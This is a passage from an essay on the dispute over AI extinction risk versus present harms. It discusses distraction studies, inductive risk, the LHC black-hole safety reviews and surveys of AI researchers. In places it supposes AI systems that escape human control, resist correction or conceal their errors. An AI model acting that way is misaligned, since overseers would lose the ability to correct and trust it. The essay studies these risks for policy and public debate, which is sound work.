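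Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both the investment and the alarm about AI to ChatGPT's success, and they see no evidence that the alarm attracted the investment. But people who said they were worried about dangerous AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since raised tens of billions of dollars. Fear of AI has probably contributed to investment in it, though nobody has shown by how much. Even so, more investment doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, since some of the money could pay for work on them.

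Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside AI executives. They add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks. AI executives would probably have had ministers' attention anyway. But a list of signatories does not show whom ministers listened to, so this part of the argument remains unsettled.

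**Companies' framing.** The evidence against the claim that companies prefer to discuss distant dangers is thin. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Later that year whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety. The authors infer that companies worry about present embarrassments and would rather silence talk of harm than encourage it. But a company could do all of this and still prefer to discuss the distant future in public. Their better argument is that frightening people about one's own product is a risky way to avoid regulation.

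**Legislation.** Politicians' record is the clearest evidence against the argument. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored the dangers of smaller models. In autumn 2025 he signed both a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and a law on companion chatbots. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held back innovation. People who want protection from present harms probably have more to fear from that kind of deregulation than from the pause letter.

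The second premise is that these effects, if real, would amount to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that more attention for one subject does not always mean less for another. They cite a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. This is useful evidence, but the critics are comparing what happened with what would have happened without the extinction debate. Funding for work on bias could have grown and still have grown less than it would have otherwise.

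The distraction claim is most plausible where time or another resource is limited, as on the agenda of a two-day summit. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, but defend this by comparing it to a climate summit, where delegates discuss global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison holds only if extinction was the right subject for the summit, which the critics dispute.

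The argument also assumes, often without saying so, that the future danger deserves less attention than it gets. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely and how near the danger is, so a scientist who makes the argument without addressing those questions is relying on an unstated forecast. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the May statement, addresses them openly. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, they presumably did not think the danger was so close. This was a reasonable challenge in 2023, but it has to be made again for each new generation of systems.

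### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

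The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

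Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The test of distraction is what the same headlines did to people's views of immediate harms:

| View of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
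| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear effect |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline after correction | No clear effect |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, since a few of many tests will look significant by chance. The distraction argument predicts a fall, and the fall of 0.42 only just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. It did not recur in June, and Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

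The critics are right that the public worries more about AI's present harms than its existential ones. Participants in the experiments thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. However, reading about extinction does not seem to reduce people's worry about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes after one short reading, not budgets, laws or officials' time, where resources are more clearly limited. They also could not test whether one story displaces another. A newspaper that runs a front-page story about extinction may have no room there for one about a faulty welfare algorithm, and readers who never see the second story can't report being distracted from it. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense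 of present ones.

### One process for both kinds of risk

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel depends on a caricature in which an "ethics" camp cares about discrimination and thinks AI is overhyped, while an "alignment" camp cares about extinction and treats the problem as purely technical. The usual labels also mislead. Bias is called a "near-term" problem but may last for decades, and loss of control is called "long-term" but could do serious harm within ten years. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty program is not a safety failure.

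They do find that people close to the alignment stereotype generally think developers will eventually be able to build machines that nobody can control, while people close to the ethics stereotype consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. The first group also tends to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second tends to give priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. But many researchers fit neither description, and members of both supposed camps want stronger regulation, worry about competition between companies, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to reverse later.

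A single process can examine both present and long-term risks. A citizens' jury considering AI agents in a benefits office could ask who checks their decisions, who can switch them off, and what happens if they resist correction or conceal errors. The answers would matter both to a claimant who has lost her income and to someone who fears much more powerful agents. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present harms can also help prevent extreme ones. Price (2024) told *Nature*'s editors in *Big bang, low bar* that good regulation has to deal with both.

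Loi and colleagues would answer that such cooperation fails if some participants think extinction outweighs everything else. They are right about those participants, because no amount of evidence about benefit claimants would change their priorities. The practical remedy is to prevent them from setting the agenda alone. Bristow and colleagues suggest making different departments responsible for different risks, and using public assemblies so that no one community controls the decisions. Somebody still has to divide the time, and under RRI the participants should have a say in that too.

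Bristow and colleagues also report that some people on the ethics side want researchers who warn of extinction to first admit that their warnings, correct or not, can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. This is a reasonable request under reflexivity, and a sincere researcher loses little by agreeing to it. A sceptical scientist should likewise admit that companies can use her scepticism to avoid regulation.

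### What worried members of the public are still owed

Some members of the public fear losing control of AI, and they count as the public even if they are a minority. Many may have learned this fear from a billionaire's open letter, but people get most of their worries about technology, including those about bias, from somebody else. A scientist who tells them that the fear serves the technology industry has explained where it came from without addressing whether it is correct.

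The opposite mistake is to treat people's lack of alarm as ignorance. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, but that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and have a poor grasp of exponential growth. This explanation may be right, but it applies the deficit model to people who are not alarmed, some of whom may have thought about extinction and decided that their jobs matter more.

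What a scientist owes worried people depends on what she has told them. A scientist who says only that she studies bias because it harms people now has explained her priorities without making a forecast. She doesn't have to explain her views on superintelligence, and people who fear it have no claim to an equal share of her time or of public money. If she adds that loss of control is science fiction, she has made a forecast and has the same duties to explain and engage as any other sceptical scientist. The existence of more urgent problems is not a reason to think her forecast is right.

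Funders and learned societies owe more because they run the public consultations. They should ask people what worries them before writing the agenda, and if some participants raise loss of control over AI, they should find someone who can answer them. They can still spend most of the consultation on present harms if participants want that.

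## How much explanation a small chance of catastrophe calls for

A sceptical scientist asked at a public consultation about losing control of AI could reply that the chance is tiny, without explaining why. That is a reasonable answer about most unlikely dangers, since nobody expects an engineer to explain at length why a lift will not fall. People disagree about whether such an answer is enough when the unlikely event would kill everyone. Some think the scientist owes reasons, while others think she owes only accurate information.

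### The cost of a wrong dismissal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* credits Richard Rudner with the most influential argument about inductive risk, the harm that a wrong judgement could do. Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has decided that the remaining chance of error is small enough. How small it has to be depends on what the error would do. For example, patients die of a drug's side effects if regulators wrongly judge it safe, or of a disease it would have treated if they wrongly judge it unsafe.

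A little arithmetic shows how this works for a feared catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm from wrongly dismissing it, and C the harm from wrongly taking it seriously. Dismissing it does less expected harm only if

p × L < (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p < C / (C + L).

If a wrong dismissal would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a scientist has to be more than 99 per cent sure there is no danger before dismissing it. If it would be a million times as bad, the probability of the danger has to be below about one in a million. Higher stakes don't make the danger any more likely. Heather Douglas insists that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but may not stand in for evidence.

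C, what people give up by taking the danger seriously, depends on the response. If the response is to halt AI research, C includes the medicines and other benefits that people would lose, and sceptics are right to count them. If it is to publish a few pages of reasons, C is a few days' work. A danger can therefore be far too unlikely to justify a ban but still likely enough to deserve an explanation.

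The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report the evidence, perhaps with a probability, and let other people decide what to do. Gregor Betz argued similarly in 2013 that scientists can avoid most of these value judgements by stating their uncertainty carefully. A sceptic who says "I put it at about 1 per cent, and I am not very confident" is following this advice, but one who calls loss of control science fiction has rejected the hypothesis. Isaac Levi thought that a profession's shared standards, such as the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, could settle how much evidence is enough. AI researchers have no such standard for forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

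### Price's argument

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks well-qualified people neglect this point because it has no slogan. He suggests "big bang, low bar". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Good institutions already follow this rule. Emergency departments treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients, because missing a real one can cost a life.
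3. A new technology has no record of accidents from which to write checklists, so decision makers have to listen to the people best placed to see a danger, however unwelcome the message.
4. Some leading AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the probabilities that people give are far from tiny.
5. The case for setting their warning aside therefore has to meet a much higher standard than the case for taking it seriously, even when other experts make it.

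Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued for hours that cold weather could make the booster rockets' seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

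He applies the rule to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He argues that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty such high stakes require, yet it called them "fearmongering" and questioned the motives behind them. He considers this "little short of reckless", though he takes no position on whether the warnings are correct. The editors also contrasted existential risks with "actual risks". This implies a forecast, which weakens the possible defence that they were only saying what deserves attention now.

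The *Challenger* comparison makes the case for fearing AI look stronger than it is, as Price partly admits. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of a future superintelligent machine, and eminent AI researchers disagree about the risk. His rule still applies when experts are divided, because it concerns how sure the sceptics need to be. But he asks only that sceptics estimate realistically how likely they are to be wrong, which they could do in private, and the argument for doing it in public comes from physics.

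### The collider reviews

The Large Hadron Collider collides particles at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. Others feared that it would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. Nearly all particle physicists thought such disasters practically impossible, but some still published detailed arguments explaining why.

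Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the reviews, starting with those for an earlier collider at Brookhaven on Long Island. He is a law professor who wanted to help courts judge such disputes, and he is hard on the physicists. On black holes, the reviews went like this:

| Year | Reviewers | Main reason for thinking black holes no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Four physicists, for Brookhaven | Collisions are far too weak to make one | In 2001 theorists suggested that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra dimensions |
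| 2003 | Six scientists, one of them from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC | Any black hole would evaporate almost at once | In 2004 two physicists called it an open question whether real black holes evaporate |
| 2008 | Two physicists, then a five-member CERN safety group, then CERN's science policy committee | Even a lasting black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or would already have destroyed dense stars | An astrophysicist disputed two assumptions |

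The safety group published its reasoning in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times at energies at least as high as the LHC's. These collisions are equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a head-on collision could stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, the two physicists in the table, had therefore worked out what a black hole would do if it never evaporated. They found that it would take billions of years to become dangerous in a universe with seven or more dimensions, but with five dimensions they could guarantee only 300,000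 years of safety.

To close that gap, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. If LHC collisions could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them inside these stars too, and the black holes would have destroyed the stars early. The two physicists found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field to show that this had not happened.

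Johnson notices that whenever one reason weakened, the physicists produced another with equal confidence, and he suspects that they commissioned the arguments to reassure people. The physicist Francesco Calogero had complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. But Johnson overstates how far the physicists retreated, because the 2008 review still expected black holes to evaporate and added arguments that would hold if they did not. The 2004 doubts about evaporation mattered for safety only because CERN had published that its safety case relied on evaporation, so physicists knew which part to strengthen.

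Johnson's criticism of the wording is better supported. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee wrote of proof excluding "any possibility" of danger. The evidence did not improve between the first statement and the last, and readers could discover this because all three documents were public.

### How the physicists treated their critics

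CERN's scientists answered critics unevenly. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, calculated that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth in a little over five years. CERN did not reply formally, but arranged for Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment. Nicolai found Rössler's argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, where people worried about black holes were unlikely to look.

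In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga questioned both the model of black holes that Giddings and Mangano had used and their assumption about the smallest size a black hole could have. Within 19 days, Giddings and Mangano answered the first point in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), accusing him of using a formula inconsistently, but they did not mention the second. Plaga added an appendix rejecting their objections and maintaining that there was a "residual catastrophic risk". In 2009, the two physicists whose model he had borrowed and a colleague published a paper arguing that the model gave no cause for alarm.

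The tone was often poor. John Ellis, a member of the safety group, called opponents "nuts" and told colleagues that the best answer was to get the machine working. Johnson points out that running it would prove little, because a slow-growing black hole could sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time. The LHC has been colliding particles since late 2009, and its detectors have found no microscopic black holes.

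Despite their faults, these reviews gave outsiders with the right training an argument they could challenge, which the 2009 AAAI panel's report did not. AI researchers could not have made an equally strong case, though, because nature has not already tested superintelligent machines, so they have no evidence like the eight white dwarfs. A sceptic can't be expected to match the physicists' evidence, but without it she also can't claim to be as confident as they were.

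### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster, though Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support a probability that small.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The public needs the probability of disaster, full stop. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

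P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is right and the second covers the case where it contains a serious mistake. An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, its argument has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if it is not. Then

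P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.00000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001.

The result is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the report's figure, and more than 99.9 per cent of it comes from the chance that the argument fails. Refining the experts' estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total. But if other people checked the argument and raised confidence in it from 95 to 99 per cent, the total would fall to about one in 5,000.

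Outsiders therefore need the reasons as well as the conclusion. Someone who hears only "one in a million" must trust the speaker about P(A), the number that matters most here.

Serious mistakes in scientific papers are common enough to worry about. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. They distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. An error in the model caused an American hydrogen bomb to explode in 1954 with 15 megatons of force instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. An error in the theory led Lord Kelvin to put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity warms the planet. Small chances of error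 also add up in long arguments. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one step is wrong.

A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. In the illustrative example, two independent arguments that each had a 5 per cent chance of failing would both fail one time in 400, and the total risk would drop to about one in 20,000. Giddings and Mangano's paper does this, using later arguments to cover the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. An AI sceptic can do the same by arguing that dangerous systems are far off and, separately, that engineers could control them. But if both arguments assume that progress will be gradual, a sudden advance could invalidate both.

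The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). If the illustrative 2 per cent were one in a million, the total would be one in a million too, and the correction would disappear. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for the LHC. Much of the AI dispute is about this number. Some sceptics think that machines would stay under control by default even if a particular argument for safety failed, while many worried researchers expect disaster by default. A sceptic who takes the first view should say so and explain why, because her conclusion depends on it.

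### Who has to explain first

Each side tends to think the burden of proof is on the other. In a 2021 survey of AI risk scepticism, Yampolskiy puts it on developers. He argues that manufacturers have to show their products are safe, so safety researchers do not have to prove that AI is dangerous. He concedes that this standard is nearly impossible to meet. People can't prove that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, he notes, and the most he hopes for from a more capable agent is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". A rule that no developer can satisfy is in effect a ban, and he suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence. Proponents of a moratorium need to defend it separately, including by explaining what people would lose.

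The product comparison gives a company a reason to publish its safety case, but it does not apply to sceptics who neither build nor sell AI.

Sceptics reply that people who make extraordinary forecasts have to support them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's version as a series of premises: the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and this claim cannot be tested. He also finds the claim contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug to derail it. The usual worry about badly chosen goals does not involve this contradiction.

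*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people find the danger extraordinary because they picture one film-like scenario, when AI could go wrong in a great many ways. How extraordinary the danger seems also depends on how it is described. The claim that machines will exterminate us sounds extraordinary, but it would also be unprecedented for people to keep control indefinitely of machines that outthink them. Demanding empirical proof is a further problem because, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, gathering such evidence typically means building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

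What each person has to explain should depend on what they want others to do. A campaigner who wants a government to restrict AI should show that the danger justifies the restrictions. A company that wants to release a powerful system should show why it is safe enough. A scientist who wants people to stop worrying should explain why she thinks they can. But critics must first describe a danger clearly enough for someone to answer it, as I. J. Good did for self-improving machines in 1965.

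### Whether every imaginable disaster needs an answer

The obvious objection to this reasoning is that anyone can invent a catastrophe, so if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always matter, scientists will never do anything but write rebuttals. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the related point that governments have to prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasion.

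Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out completely, but no plausible mechanism connects the two events, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. Price answers the objection by relying on experts to identify credible dangers, and adds that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. His second point works only if those probabilities deserve some trust.

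In practice, opponents of the LHC came up with only about five disaster scenarios, and arguments from cosmic rays helped physicists answer four of them. The fifth came almost entirely from a blogger, Alan Gillis, who feared that the liquid helium cooling the magnets could explode like a small supernova. Two theorists at CERN answered him in a paper, partly by pointing out that physicists had seen such explosions only in rubidium, which is very different from helium. Answering this weak worry took a few pages, which anyone who raised it again could read.

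### Thorstad's doubts about high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who worry about extinction often give much higher probabilities than their arguments support. His blog, *Reflective Altruism*, examines estimates such as those in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and from unaligned AI alone at one in ten. Ord also co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, and the formula applies to his estimates too. If a long argument concludes that catastrophe is likely, the chance of a mistake somewhere in it should usually lower the estimate.

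In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gives a careful version of the demand for extraordinary evidence. He argues that a long period of accelerating self-improvement would be remarkable, so its defenders need strong evidence for it. He finds their main arguments too weak. He also gives reasons to expect that self-improvement would not keep accelerating. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Another is that a process with many parts tends to go only as fast as its slowest part.

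AI now does a growing share of AI research, so critics can test these reasons by checking whether the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the problems. Evidence that it does would seriously weaken Thorstad's case, though it would not show that people will lose control of AI.

He also argues that if every century carried a one in six risk of extinction, humanity would survive only about five more centuries on average. Preventing a catastrophe in this century would then save a much shorter future than many people suppose when they count the loss of all future generations as the worst part of extinction. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the risk will fall sharply later. The deaths of eight billion living people would still be enough to make L enormous.

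Thorstad's arguments may justify lowering an estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 1 per cent or much less, but they don't justify treating it as too small to discuss, and he has discussed it at length himself.

### When a concern has earned an answer

Several writers have proposed numerical thresholds for risk. *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a danger deserves urgent investigation if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. A reader objects that there is little evidence such technology is near. Price borrows a rough upper limit for acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which by his figures has about one serious accident per ten million flights. He does not say whether the equivalent of a flight would be a year of research, the release of a single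 model or something else. Ord and colleagues show that a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they chose only as an illustration, would require the chance of the LHC destroying the Earth to be below about one in 6.5 million.

All these thresholds require a probability of catastrophe, which is disputed. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that estimates of AI catastrophe rest on little empirical evidence and are often experts' best guesses. He recommends other ways of handling uncertainty as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep such estimates out of policy altogether. If they are right, sceptics can't use a low estimate to justify a brief explanation either.

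The threshold for explanation doesn't have to be numerical. A concern deserves an answer if somebody has described how the harm would come about, people with relevant knowledge find the description plausible, and no published reply already deals with it. The concern about the pencil fails the first condition. The concern about exploding helium barely met all three, and a short paper was enough to answer it. Loss of control over AI easily meets them, since some of the researchers who build the most capable systems fear it. A sceptic who dismisses it in public therefore owes an argument that a specialist could check, or a reference to one.

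## What surveys and structured debates show about the disagreement

A scientist who publishes her reasons for doubting that humans will lose control of AI is mainly explaining a settled view to the public if nearly all AI researchers agree with her. If many of them are worried, she also has specialists to answer. Several large surveys provide evidence of how common each view is, but people on both sides quote them selectively. Researchers have also brought sceptics and worried people together to see whether discussion reduces their disagreement.

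### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest of these surveys. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written recent AI papers on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before journals review them. They analysed 4,260 replies, which came from 4.3 per cent of the people invited, and published their paper in March 2026. The 7.6 per cent response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77 per cent of them were at universities or research organisations.

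The best-known result comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
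| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". Karanam, the team's main coder, drew the same conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* but added that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

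Answers about very capable AI are spread over several categories. The team filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, and an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. Adding safety, disempowerment and advanced AI to the categories for existential risk and alignment gives a total of at most 12 per cent, since some answers may be counted twice. That is still a small minority, but more than three times the headline figure.

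### What a greatest worry leaves out

Respondents could name only one worry, so the answers can't show how many researchers dismiss the others. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of eventually killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of spreading misinformation this year. Most would probably name misinformation, and the share naming extinction might well be about 3 per cent, although nobody dismisses it. In the real survey, only 1.3 per cent named damage to the environment, but the other 98.7 per cent probably don't all think AI does none.

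The result is evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but a sceptic cannot cite it to show that 97 per cent of her colleagues agree with her.

Counting sceptics requires a survey that asks about the risk directly. A 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, came close. It asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who answered, 36 per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed. But only 327 of 6,323 people took part, all from one branch of the field, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

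### The AI Impacts survey

The main rival to the UCL survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers said in October 2023. The survey team had written to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 per cent replied. The team offered payment and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so that people worried about the risks would not be especially likely to respond.

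The researchers asked every respondent about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Median probability | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example in human extinction | 5% | 38% |
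| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median probability for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Grace and colleagues found a larger effect of the same kind when they asked about dates. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same.

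The respondents also misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI had done both mathematical tasks by 2026.

The exact medians therefore deserve little weight, and the spread of opinion is more informative. Of the respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Overall, 42 per cent of respondents put that chance below 5 per cent, and 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many respondents would not clearly belong in either camp.

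The two surveys conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information came first, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Every scenario drew that level of concern from more than 30 per cent, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Misinformation also came first when the UCL team gave people a list of harms to tick, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 per cent chose it. A researcher could tell UCL that she worries most about fake news and tell AI Impacts that she puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent without contradicting herself.

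### Objections to the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts questions undermine the value of the findings. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides uncertainty, treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of framing the risks. The last complaint goes too far, because the eleven scenarios included bias and inequality, and respondents could add their own.

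Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other criticisms. Tom Dietterich, who sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel and later became the association's president, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that some told respondents to assume that people would build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the sample left out the main AI ethics conferences. Some critics also mentioned that AI Impacts takes money from funders who campaign about existential risk.

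Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the questions. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. That is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers flooded the survey, but it doesn't address Dietterich's main point, that most respondents were not doing careful risk analysis, because a representative group of respondents can still be guessing.

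Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are most useful for disproving the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do disprove that claim, and they also count against a sceptic who reassures the public by saying that experts see no danger, regardless of how good the sceptic's own reasons are.

She also criticises the UCL survey for its response rate of about 4 per cent, for reporting no attempt to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents, and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The UCL paper partly explains the exclusions, because the team kept only people who had ticked a consent box. The other two criticisms stand. UCL also offered no payment, which probably left it with a larger share of people who had something they wanted to say, and the team itself assumes some bias of this kind.

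### Researchers and the public

In the UCL survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 57 per cent of the public thought so. The 87 per cent includes 33 per cent who thought the two roughly equal. The comparison is inexact because the researchers came from all over the world, though those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

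The British public and researchers differ mostly over AI's benefits. More than a third of the public expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of researchers. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

In a 2025 paper based on 2,352 AI scientists, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard reported that about 41 per cent were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) had reported that American AI scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but that the scientists saw more benefit.

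The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with American adults in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, give these figures:

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
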